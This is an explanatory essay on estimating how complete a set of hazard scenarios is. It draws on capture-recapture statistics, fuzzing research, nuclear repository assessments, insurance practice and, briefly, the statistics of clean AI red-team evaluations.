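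One reason is that the client sets the scope. The US military billed Millennium Challenge 2002, a large war game, as an experiment that would give the opposing force some freedom of action. The officer who commanded that force raised concerns, and the Board concluded that the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that ruled out free play. A game played within a plan's assumptions can also miss what is wrong with the plan. Japanese planners rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it disabled most of the American battleships. According to the Board, the war games never addressed whether the harbour's workshops and oil stores would have been better targets. (The Board had the benefit of six decades of hindsight.)

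Clients can also ignore the findings. The Board couldn't tell whether the beginners' countermeasures had much effect on the missile defence programme, even though some had worked in flight. It recommends that a red team report to a senior official outside the programme under review, as the Navy's team did. It also warns that a team becomes one more outside critic if it is too far from the decision, and may start to work out what its sponsor wants to hear if it is too close.

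A red team with a fixed budget also has to stop when the money runs out, even if it is still finding new scenarios, so its list may be incomplete. The Board names tight resources as one reason mock adversaries fail to provide much of a challenge. Its members also recalled that the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear objective.

A parallel analysis has some of the same weaknesses. The client still sets the scope for both teams, and usually has to pay for both analyses. Caseley and colleagues point out that defence ministries often fund two competing companies anyway, and an experienced auditor needed very little time to match most of the hazards in their logs. A town with only one planner could limit the second search to the hospital, where a missing scenario would do the most harm.

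## Estimating how many scenarios remain unfound

If two teams search the same system separately and find mostly the same scenarios, there may be few left to find. If their lists are mostly different, a third team would probably add more. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many animals live in an area from the few they catch, and software engineers have borrowed their formulas to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

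### Overlap between two lists

The simplest formula comes from a method called capture-recapture. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. Here, the scenarios on the first team's list correspond to the marked fish.

Suppose the first team finds 40 scenarios and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team therefore found half of the first team's scenarios. If it was equally good at finding all the others, it found half of everything there is to find. Its 30 scenarios are then half of the total, so the total is 60. In symbols, the second team's success rate is both m/n₁ and n₂/N, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of scenarios on both and N is the unknown total. Setting the two fractions equal gives

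N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different scenarios, so about ten remain unfound.

With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is roughly √(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m³), which here is 5.5, so between zero and about 20 scenarios could be missing even if the method's assumptions hold. The result also depends heavily on how the auditor matches entries. The estimate rises to 80, with 25 unfound, if she decides that five of the 20 matches pair different scenarios, and falls to 48, with three unfound, if she instead accepts five more matches.

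Software teams use capture-recapture when several people inspect the same document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes it as a way to decide whether to continue inspecting. The paper reports that capture-recapture has been more accurate than fitting a curve to the defects found so far, but that it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates. The calculation itself is possible with two inspectors and, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), requires only the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found.

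### When some scenarios are harder to find

The derivation assumed that the second team was as likely to find a scenario the first team had missed as one the first team had found. This is rarely true, because scenarios that one team misses are often hard for everybody to find.

Imagine a system with 100 scenarios, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. Two teams search it independently and get average results:

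| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that exist | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Chance that a team finds each one | 90% | 5% | – |
| Found by each team | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Found by both teams | 32.4 | 0.15 | 32.55 |
| Found by at least one team | 39.6 | 5.85 | 45.45 |

The formula gives 39 × 39 / 32.55, or about 47 scenarios. The teams have found about 45, so the auditor would conclude that their combined list is 97% complete when it actually contains fewer than half of the scenarios. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy scenarios, so the estimate is roughly the number of easy ones and leaves out most of the rest.

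The size of the error follows from a general rule. Let p be the chance that the first team finds a particular scenario and q the chance that the second team does. On average, the formula gives approximately

N × (average p × average q) / (average of p × q)

If the same scenarios are hard for both teams to find, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. Hiring teams that have never met doesn't solve this. The two defence companies, for example, found 46 hazards between them, and their final hazard logs give an estimated total of 47. The estimate would still have been 47 if their shared methods had led both companies to miss another 50 hazards.

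The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a hospital has 50 technical scenarios and 50 that involve staff. A team of engineers finds 80% of the technical ones and 20% of the others, while a team of nurses does the reverse. Each team finds 50 scenarios and they share 16, so the formula gives a total of about 156, when there are only 100 and the teams have found 84 of them. An auditor should prefer an overestimate, which prompts another search, to an underestimate, which would lead her to stop. This is a good reason to choose teams with different expertise, even though it makes the estimate less accurate.

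Adding more teams helps reveal the problem. If four teams search the system with 40 easy and 60 hard scenarios, the average results are:

| Number of teams that find a scenario | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Four | 26.2 |
| Three | 11.7 |
| Two | 2.8 |
| One | 10.4 |
| None | 48.9 |

If all the scenarios were equally easy to find, the numbers would not fall to 2.8 and then rise again to 10.4. The rise suggests a second group of scenarios that teams find only by luck. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao uses the number found by exactly one team (f₁) and by exactly two (f₂) to estimate how many remain unfound. For t teams, the estimate is

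(t − 1)/t × f₁² / (2f₂)

This gives about 15 unfound scenarios, for a total of 66. That is closer to the truth than 47, but still a third too low. Chao's method is meant to give a lower bound when some items are much rarer than others. No formula based on these counts can detect scenarios that none of the four teams could have found. If the system had 500 more of these, only the last row of the table would change.

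If an auditor has matched the entries generously and the teams have similar expertise, she can therefore treat a high estimate as good evidence that the list is incomplete. A low estimate is less trustworthy, because it may be low only because the teams think alike.

### Withholding known scenarios

An auditor can use seeded omissions to measure how well a team searches, without hiring a second team. Suppose she removes 20 scenarios from the list and gives the system to a team that hasn't seen them. The team finds 14 of the 20, a recovery rate of 70%, and also finds 21 scenarios that were never on the list. If it found 70% of the unlisted scenarios too, there were 21 / 0.7 = 30 of them, and nine remain unfound.

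This is capture-recapture again, with the withheld scenarios in place of the first team's list. The team found 35 scenarios, so the formula gives 20 × 35 / 14 = 50, which is the 20 withheld scenarios plus 30 unlisted ones. But a sample of 20 is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 46% to 88%, and there could be anywhere from 24 to 46 unlisted scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that seeded and real omissions are equally hard to find. They probably aren't, because somebody had already thought of every seeded one. If the team had a 35% chance of finding a scenario that nobody had listed, then 60 existed and 39 remain. If the chance was 7%, then 300 existed and 279 remain. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, 14 seeded scenarios recovered and 21 new ones found, so the auditor can't tell which percentage is right.

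The auditor can make the assumption more reasonable by choosing the seeds carefully. Scenarios that the original analysts found late, that only one of them suggested, or that they added after an accident are probably better substitutes for unknown scenarios than the first five anybody mentioned. She should also report recovery rates separately for different types of scenario. A team that recovers nine of ten equipment failures and five of ten management failures has the same overall rate of 70%, but the auditor can see from the separate rates that she should look for more management failures next.

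### Finds that turn up only once

In accident records, the same type of event can appear many times, and these repetitions allow a different estimate. Suppose the riverside town's planner collects 200 reports of floods in similar towns and sorts them by type. Twelve types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new type is

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

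where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the number of reports.

This works because a report taken at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type will be absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 whose type appears only once, which has a probability of 6%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to the wartime work of Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good on German naval codes.

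The 6% is a probability, so we can't use it to work out how many types are missing. There could be one missing type that accounts for 6% of floods, or 600 that account for 0.01% each. Good–Turing can be accurate even when most of a list is missing. In the example with four teams, the lists contain 156 entries in total, and 10.4 scenarios appear on only one list, so the estimate is that 6.7% of a fifth team's entries would be new. This is close to the true figure of 6.3%. But an auditor who concluded that the combined list was 93% complete would be wrong, since 49 of the 100 scenarios are missing.

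The estimate is least informative about catastrophes. A type of flood that has not yet been reported and accounts for one report in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next report is new, even if that flood would destroy the town. The estimate also applies only if the next report comes from the same conditions as the previous ones. Reports from before a dam was built upstream do little to help the planner estimate how many kinds of dam failure they have missed.

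An auditor can also check whether new finds are becoming rarer over time. In research on attacks on language models, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of attacks appear to extend an existing taxonomy. The total includes repeat mentions of older attacks.

### How accurate the estimates are in software testing

Researchers have tested these estimates most thoroughly on fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. A fuzzer can run millions of tests and record everything it finds, so the data are much better than any collection of scenario lists.

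Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each route that an input can take through a program as a species and applied the ecologists' formulas. He ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs, ten times each for 100 hours. Nobody knew how many routes the programs had, so he compared the early estimates with the estimates at 100 hours. The average estimate came within 10% of that benchmark in the first 12 hours for four programs and took 48 hours for the other two.

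The estimates worked well for a simple program called json. After six hours, the fuzzer had found 2,612 routes through it, which was 98.7% of the total according to the formula. It found only 53 more in the next 94 hours.

One of the difficult programs was libxml2, which reads a common type of data file. Böhme let the fuzzer continue for 800 hours. The last column divides the average number of routes found by the average estimated share:

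| Hours of testing | Routes found | Estimated share found | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,071 | 57.3% | 8,850 |
| 48 | 6,672 | 67.3% | 9,910 |
| 100 | 7,656 | 66.0% | 11,600 |
| 800 | 10,846 | – | – |

By 800 hours, the fuzzer had found more routes than the estimates at six and 48 hours implied existed. Between 48 and 100 hours, it found almost 1,000 new routes, and its estimated completeness fell slightly. The estimate did correctly show that the search was far from finished, and a tester who used it only for that would have made the right decision. But the benchmark was still rising, so an estimate "within 10%" of it could be too low.

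For ffmpeg, a video library, the early estimate was instead too high. The estimate made at six hours implied about 3,370 routes, but by 100 hours the fuzzer had found only 2,568 and was finding hardly any more.

Later work hasn't settled whether estimates of the total are more often too low or too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found that estimators systematically tended to underestimate the total. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by much the same group, describes existing estimates as inaccurate, unstable and often too high.

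The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can determine in general which parts of a large program an input could reach. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose to test 12 estimators on artificial programs designed to have a known answer. For real programs, they propose a consistency check. Researchers usually group a fuzzer's results into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes before applying the formulas. If using 60-minute intervals instead changes the estimate much, the estimate is probably unreliable. An auditor could do something similar with scenario lists by merging closely related entries and recalculating the estimate.

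#### Searches that learn and finds that come in clusters

Many fuzzers break an assumption behind the formulas because they save inputs that produce new program behaviour and build further inputs from them. The chance of finding a particular fault therefore rises during the search, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), research on this problem shows that existing approaches significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

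In one of Böhme's ten runs on an image library, the number of routes stayed near 2,000 for most of the first 65 hours and then jumped to about 2,500. A tester who saw the count level off might well have stopped before the jump. Lists of scenarios are likely to grow in similar jumps. The planner's team may add almost nothing to its list for weeks, then quickly think of a dozen more scenarios once somebody realises that floodwater can carry chemicals.

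Those dozen scenarios would also distort the Good–Turing estimate, because each appears only once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely visited section. The number of items seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of a new find rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such item. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

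On eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous size. The equivalent for scenario searches is to count the workshops that produced scenarios no other workshop mentioned. If one workshop in 20 produced 12 related scenarios of this kind and the other 19 produced none, the chance that the next workshop will produce something new is about 5%.

#### Deciding when to stop

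Attanayake and colleagues plan to evaluate a simple rule proposed for testers, which is to stop once the number of items found exactly once has fallen to the number found exactly twice. From then on, the number still unfound should be no greater than the number found once. Earlier researchers proved this bound for items that are all equally easy to find, and suspect that it holds for most real programs.

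The rule doesn't hold for the two teams with 40 easy and 60 hard scenarios. They found about 13 scenarios once and 33 twice, so under the rule no more than 13 should remain, but 55 do. Large differences in difficulty are normal in scenario lists, so an auditor would be unwise to apply the rule to them.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to what a particular search could find. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If a fuzzer never generates very large files, its estimate excludes any fault that only a very large file would trigger. In security testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. Similarly, if the planner's search is based on drawings of the hospital, it gives no estimate of the dangers outside the hospital.

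### Catalogues of driving scenarios

Developers of automated cars collect recordings of traffic and sort them into scenarios, such as a left turn across oncoming cars. They need to know whether the collection is complete enough to test a car. Most published measures compare the collection with categories chosen beforehand, and they have the same weakness as the planner's grid.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives an example in which three features, each present or absent, define eight classes of scenario. A collection containing only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage. Coarser categories inflate this figure. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a catalogue with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, can reach 100%. The paper therefore treats completeness as a separate question of whether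 the scenarios describe all the relevant details in the recordings.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a statistical approach by Hauer and colleagues, who compare recording traffic to drawing balls from an urn. They suppose that an unseen category exists, assign it a probability, and calculate how many recordings are needed to be reasonably sure of having seen every category. If a category makes up one in 1,000 recordings, 2,995 recordings give a 95% chance of including it at least once. If it makes up one in a million, about three million recordings are needed for the same chance.

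This calculation helps plan how much to record, but the analyst has to supply the probability of the unseen category, and somebody has to recognise the category when it appears. If the labels include only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, a horse on the motorway may be labelled "other obstacle", however many recordings there are. To test a completeness claim, developers could record traffic in a different city and let people who hadn't seen the catalogue invent their own categories. The share of new recordings that didn't fit the old catalogue would directly measure what it lacked.

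### What a clean test proves

AI developers often test whether a model will do something harmful and report that it never did. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides.

If a model behaves harmfully in 1% of trials, the chance that 299 independent trials will all be clean is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. Those odds halve after 138 clean trials, and fall by a factor of ten after 458 and a factor of 100 after 915.

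The number of trials grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Result wanted from clean trials | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result by luck | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

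If a developer can run 100,000 trials, the limit is a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, the trials can't halve the odds even if none of them produces the harm. The limit depends on Kaur's choice of comparison. If the alternative were a model that never causes the harm, the limit would be about 0.7 in 100,000, which is still far too high for a catastrophe that could follow from a single failure in millions of uses.

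These figures assume that the trials are independent, and test questions often aren't. Writers tend to produce many versions of the same question, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 versions of each question and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their answers, 520 questions provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. When an expert tries 100 approaches and adapts each to the last response, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial.

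One skilled attempt can still provide more evidence than hundreds of fixed questions. Suppose an expert would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the expert fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. The developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by having the expert attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability, which serves the same purpose as a seeded omission. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

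A clean result also applies only to the kinds of questions tested. Unless there is reason to think real users will ask similar questions, the result puts no upper limit on how often the model will cause harm in use.

The more basic limitation for an auditor of a scenario set is that nobody can test for a harm until somebody has listed it. A town engineer who operated the sluice gate 915 times without a failure would have good evidence that the gate is reliable, but she would learn nothing about groundwater.

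## When regulators and insurers accept a set as complete enough

Regulators have to decide whether to license a nuclear waste repository without proof that no scenario is missing. Insurers have the same problem when they price flood cover. Both have worked out ways to accept an incomplete list. Regulators may never find out if they were wrong to accept one, while insurers usually find out within a few years.

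### Features, events and processes

A deep repository is a network of tunnels hundreds of metres underground, where metal canisters, clay and rock separate the waste from people. Assessments of these repositories cover at least 10,000 years and sometimes a million, so analysts have no accident record to learn from. They start instead with a list of features, events and processes (FEPs). A feature is a physical part of the repository or its surroundings, such as the clay around a canister. An event, such as a meteorite impact, is brief compared with the assessment period. A process, such as corrosion, lasts for much of that period.

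*Review of Scenario Selection Approaches for Performance Assessment of High-Level Waste Repositories* (Bonano and Baca, 1994) describes a procedure that Sandia National Laboratories developed for the NRC. Analysts list every event and process they can think of that might harm the repository's performance. They sort the entries by cause (nature, people, the waste or the repository), which makes gaps easier to notice. Then they screen out the unimportant entries and combine the rest into scenarios. If two ways for waste to escape and three ways for it to travel remain, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, because each of the five can either happen or not. Finally, the analysts screen the scenarios and assign a probability to each one that remains.

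Two competent teams can follow these steps and produce different scenarios because the steps rely heavily on judgement. Bonano and Baca point out that this makes it hard to reconcile the applicant's set with the regulator's.

Both sides can compare a scenario set with a list compiled by others. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2019) has 268 entries, counting headings, and is meant to suit any deep repository. Its five groups cover outside influences, the waste packages, the repository, the surrounding rock and the environment at the surface. The agency recommends that assessors or reviewers use the list to audit a finished assessment for omissions. National waste organisations often match their own lists to it entry by entry.

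This check measures how much of a stated reference set a project has covered, and a project can get a high figure without much effort. One of the 268 entries is "Accidents and unplanned events", which a team could tick after considering a dropped canister but not a rockfall.

The lists are also less independent than they look. The agency revised the 2019 edition after reviewing national lists, and in 2024 the Nuclear Energy Agency updated it again after reviewing a catalogue from SKB, the Swedish waste company. Waste organisations therefore check their national lists against an international list that the national lists helped shape. This is a good way to spread one country's idea to the others, but it can't reveal something that every country overlooked. A match between the lists is much weaker evidence of completeness than a match between two teams that worked separately.

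### Following a volcano through the screening

In the 1980s, the US government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the place to bury its most radioactive waste. By November 1998, the project's initial list had 1,573 entries. Analysts accepted entries from any source and deleted none at that stage, so even far-fetched ideas stayed on the list until someone gave a reason to drop them.

One of the dangers was a volcano erupting through the repository. An analyst who wanted to drop it could try four rules. The first three come from the Sandia procedure:

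| Rule | Question | Answer for the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reasonableness | Could it happen at this site? | Yes, volcanoes have erupted in the region |
| Probability | Is the chance at least 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years? | It depends on the estimate |
| Consequence | Could it noticeably raise the radiation dose? | Yes, magma could damage the waste packages |
| Regulation | Do the rules settle the question? | They require an assessment unless the chance is below the cut-off |

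The decision therefore depends on the probability. One chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years is the same as 1 in 100 million per year. The US Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety report in its licence application, includes a table of published estimates of the chance that a volcanic event would hit the repository.

Suppose the best estimate is 2 in 100 million per year, so the volcano stays on the list. If an analyst split it into four scenarios, one for each quarter of the repository, each would have a chance of 0.5 in 100 million per year. All four would then fall below the cut-off, although the danger would be the same. Tosoni and colleagues warn about this problem.

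DOE kept volcanic events in its analysis of Yucca Mountain and combined them with earthquakes and early failures of the repository's components. Each of the three can occur or not, so there are 2³ = 8 sets of scenarios, including one in which none of them occurs.

To calculate the dose, analysts started with the set in which nothing unusual happens and added the extra dose from each kind of event. In the simplified form that Tosoni and colleagues give, this is

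expected dose ≈ D₀ + p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

where D₀ is the dose when nothing unusual happens, p is the probability that a kind of event occurs at least once, and d is the average extra dose if it does. Adding the doses is valid only if the events don't make each other worse. If an earthquake weakened the canisters and magma reached them afterwards, the extra dose might be larger than the sum.

Screening entries one at a time has a similar weakness. An old borehole and a wetter climate might each be harmless, but together they could give water a path to the waste. The chances of excluded events also add up. If analysts drop 100 independent events, each with a chance just under 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one happens is almost 1%. The NRC's guidance for reactors limits the combined size of the accident sequences analysts drop, and a reviewer could apply a similar limit here.

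When a regulation excludes an entry, the analyst doesn't have to show that the entry is unimportant. The rules for Yucca Mountain let DOE analyze only three effects of an earthquake: damage to the tunnels, failure of the waste packages and a change in the height of the water table. DOE could ignore any other effect, whether or not it mattered.

Regulators also use rules when they think nobody can estimate a probability. In 1992, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether anyone could scientifically predict the chance that people would break into the repository, for example by drilling, over the next 10,000 years. The Academy said no, and the final regulations included a separate test for human intrusion.

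### What the reviewers of Yucca Mountain asked for

The NRC's reviewers had been questioning DOE for years before it applied in 2008. *Baseline of Risk Insights* counts 293 agreements on information that DOE would provide, over 95% of them about safety after the repository closed. Some agreements only required DOE to document work it had already done, while others required sophisticated technical investigations. Not all of them concerned the scenarios, so 293 isn't a count of gaps in the scenario list.

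For the scenarios, the reviewers wanted to see how DOE had screened the list and how the remaining entries affected one another. In slides for a meeting with the NRC, the Yucca Mountain Project rated its description of those relationships as "partially resolved". It planned to publish a table of included entries for each part of the assessment and an appendix of excluded ones. The appendix is probably more useful, because without it readers couldn't tell whether a missing entry had been rejected or overlooked, as with a deviation missing from a HAZOP record.

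The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) concludes that DOE met the requirements for safety after closure, including those for the assessment itself. The staff reached this conclusion "with reasonable expectation", a lower standard than proof. Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report* reports that the staff still recommended against authorising construction, for reasons unrelated to missing scenarios, such as unmet requirements on land and water rights.

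The scenario set passed a long and detailed review, which is decent evidence that DOE followed its procedure properly and dealt with the dangers the reviewers knew to ask about. Passing is much weaker evidence that the set was complete, because the repository was never built, and even if it had been, a mistake might not have been discovered for thousands of years.

Regulators can also accept a set after criticising it. Tosoni and colleagues report that STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, remarked that the scenario methods used for the repository at Olkiluoto might not be fully comprehensive. The Finnish government licensed construction in 2015.

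### Stopping when the verdict can't change

The field has no agreed meaning for "comprehensive", so it is hard to know what would have satisfied STUK. Tosoni and colleagues compared 14 repository assessments. In ten of them, mostly European and Asian, experts chose a small number of scenarios, and such sets are usually defended as representative. In the other four, analysts drew large numbers of possible futures at random from probability distributions. They could claim comprehensiveness if the sample was big enough, although a sample of any size contains only the factors that someone put into the model.

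The review suggests that a set should include every scenario in which a barrier misses its performance target, a definition that could work for both groups. In its example, analysts simulate the pressure on a copper canister, starting at the highest value, 60 megapascals, and working down. The copper holds at 40, so they don't need to simulate 30, 20 or 5. This saves a lot of computing, but it works only if more pressure always does more damage, and many relationships in a repository aren't so simple.

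In *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019) propose a more general rule. Analysts calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk, and the gap between them is the "residual uncertainty". The set is comprehensive if this gap is too small to change the verdict on safety, which makes the rule a numerical test of decision completeness.

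A repository might have to keep the expected dose to its neighbours below 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The analysts aren't sure of their probabilities, but every reasonable choice gives a dose between 0.04 and 0.06 mSv. That whole range is below the limit, so the set counts as comprehensive. A range of 0.12 to 0.30 mSv would also count, because the analysts would know that the repository fails. If the range were 0.04 to 0.14 mSv, they would need to do more work, because it includes doses both above and below the limit.

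Tosoni and colleagues tried the rule on a near-surface repository in Belgium, as an illustration rather than a real safety assessment. They could only place the probability of exceeding the safety threshold between 0.03% and 99%. Choosing which computer simulations to run more efficiently narrowed the range to between 3.3% and 86%, still far too wide for a verdict. They concluded that the set might not be comprehensive, which counts in the method's favor because a useful test must be able to fail some sets.

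The main objection is that analysts have to estimate the residual uncertainty from what they already know. In the Belgian case, the inputs included experts' beliefs, prior probabilities and a simulation model, all published in *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020). A factor that nobody put into the model doesn't widen the bounds. The rule also favours overconfidence, because a team that is too sure of its probabilities gets narrower bounds and reaches a verdict sooner than a careful team.

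Analysts could add an allowance for unlisted scenarios. Suppose the amount of waste in the imaginary repository is small enough that no accident could give its neighbours more than 4 mSv in a year. If unlisted scenarios have a total probability of r, the upper bound on the expected dose is at most 0.06 + 4r:

| Probability of unlisted scenarios (r) | Upper bound on the dose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
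| 0.5% | 0.08 mSv | Safe |
| 1% | 0.10 mSv | At the limit |
| 1.5% | 0.12 mSv | Undecided |

If the experts estimate r at 0.5%, the repository passes. But the students and mechanics who saw incomplete fault trees underestimated the "other" category by a factor of two to three. If the experts also underestimate r by a factor of three, its true value is 1.5%, and the analysts can no longer say that the repository is safe.

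No calculation can fix this, because any figure for r comes from people who don't know what the missing scenarios are. A reviewer can get around part of the problem by working out how likely the unlisted scenarios would have to be to change the verdict, which here is 1%. If that threshold were 30%, she could probably rely on a rough judgement that the true figure is lower, but nobody could judge reliably whether it is below 0.001%.

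The answer depends just as much on the maximum dose. If the worst accident could cause 40 mSv instead of 4, the unlisted scenarios would need a probability of only 0.1% to change the verdict. In this example, though, the amount of waste limits the dose, so the analysts can defend the maximum without listing every accident.

### Losses outside the insurer's models

Insurers estimate disaster losses with catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of possible years of storms, earthquakes or floods and calculate the claims. Non-modelled risk means the losses these models leave out. For example, a country may have no flood model, or a model may include an earthquake but not the tsunami that follows. A model may also count the damage to a factory but not the losses of customers waiting for its parts.

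The 2011 floods in Thailand made insurers take this problem more seriously. The water covered industrial estates north of Bangkok where many foreign companies, especially Japanese ones, made car parts, electronics and hard disk drives. Insured losses exceeded $10 billion, and car factories in other countries cut production because they ran short of parts. Few insurers had a model of flooding in Thailand, and many hadn't realised how much insured property stood on the same flood plain. A flood there was easy to foresee, so its omission fits Garrick's view that the worst omissions are often things analysts know about but haven't assessed.

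The Association of British Insurers published guidance on non-modelled risk in 2014. The general approach is to go through the types of disaster, countries and kinds of cover in an insurer's business, look for combinations that no model includes, and estimate the losses from them using past claims, simple scenarios or expert judgement. This resembles the flood planner's grid, but the insurer has the advantage of knowing exactly which policies it has sold.

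Suppose an insurer covers £500 million of factories in a country with no flood model. The insurer's engineers think a serious flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy 40% of the insured value. The average yearly loss is £500 million × 0.01 × 0.4 = £2 million, so the insurer should collect at least that much in extra premiums each year.

The insurer also needs enough capital or reinsurance to pay for a single flood, which would cost £200 million. European rules require capital that should be enough in 199 years out of 200. An insurer that calculates this amount with its own model has to include all its material risks, so a supervisor can object if the model leaves out a flood expected once a century. The supervisor can also ask for a reverse stress test.

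The insurer can add a percentage to its modelled losses to cover those that nobody has identified, based on past surprises. If it paid £600 million in catastrophe claims over ten years, and £120 million of that came from events its models left out, those events added 25% to the other £480 million. Adding 25% is therefore a reasonable start, although ten years is far too short a record to include the rarest disasters.

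The insurer has to classify each loss by what its models covered when the loss happened. If it buys a Thai flood model in 2012 and counts the 2011 floods as a modelled loss, its record will show fewer surprises than it had. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category has the same flaw.

Insurers can also limit their exposure to the residual without knowing what is in it. A policy limit caps the payout whatever the cause, and a policy that covers only named causes leaves all other losses with the customer. These terms may be enough to protect the insurer, but they don't prevent the damage, so a regulator responsible for the public can't use them to exclude a danger.

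### What a reviewer can demand

A reviewer should ask for the unscreened list and the reason for each deletion. She can insist that analysts apply any probability cut-off before they split a scenario into smaller ones, and that they report the combined probability of all the scenarios they removed. When they compare their list with someone else's, she can ask them to name a specific scenario for each broad entry, so that a scenario about a dropped canister doesn't count as covering all accidents.

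She may not have time to check every deletion, but she can choose some at random and ask outsiders to screen them again. Suppose the analysts deleted 200 entries and the outsiders agree with all 30 she picks. If 20 of the 200 deletions had been mistakes, the chance of picking none of them would be about 3%, so she can be fairly confident there were fewer than 20. Even one mistake could matter if it concerns a catastrophe, so she should check the deletions with the worst possible consequences herself and use the random sample for the rest.

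Finally, the regulator can ask the applicant how likely unlisted scenarios would have to be to reverse the decision, and ask it to justify the maximum harm used in that calculation. If the applicant can't defend any maximum, the regulator has no basis for saying the risk from missing scenarios is too small to matter. She can then refuse approval, or approve something smaller, such as a repository that holds less waste.

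## The argument from adaptive adversaries

A reviewer may ask how likely unlisted scenarios would have to be to reverse a decision. In doing so, they assume that the decision itself doesn't change how likely those scenarios are. This is reasonable for natural floods, since strengthening the river wall doesn't make groundwater rise more often. But a saboteur who wants to flood the town may respond to the stronger wall by looking for another way.

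The argument from adaptive adversaries uses this difference to conclude that no list of attacks stays complete for long:

1. The opponent can learn or guess what the defender has protected.
2. The opponent can choose among different means of attack.
3. The defender can't list all of those means.
4. The opponent will therefore tend to choose something the list omits, and a list that was adequate when the defender wrote it stops being adequate once the defender acts on it.

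Suppose the riverside town's planner lists three ways to open the sluice gate: breaking the lock, bribing the keeper and stealing the password for the remote control. Each would succeed with a probability of 0.6. Nobody has listed a fourth way, posing as the contractor who repaints the gate, which would succeed with a probability of 0.4. The council then pays for defences against the three listed attacks:

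| | Each listed attack | Unlisted attack | Assessment reports | Saboteur's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defences | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After the defences | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The omission made no difference before the council spent anything, because the saboteur's best option was on the list. After the spending, the reported figure was a quarter of the true one, even though nobody had invented a new attack.

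The defences did help against a saboteur who knows about the contractor, since they lowered the saboteur's best option from 0.6 to 0.4. But the council would have got the same benefit by cutting each listed attack only to 0.4, so the money it spent on getting from 0.4 to 0.1 added no protection against this saboteur.

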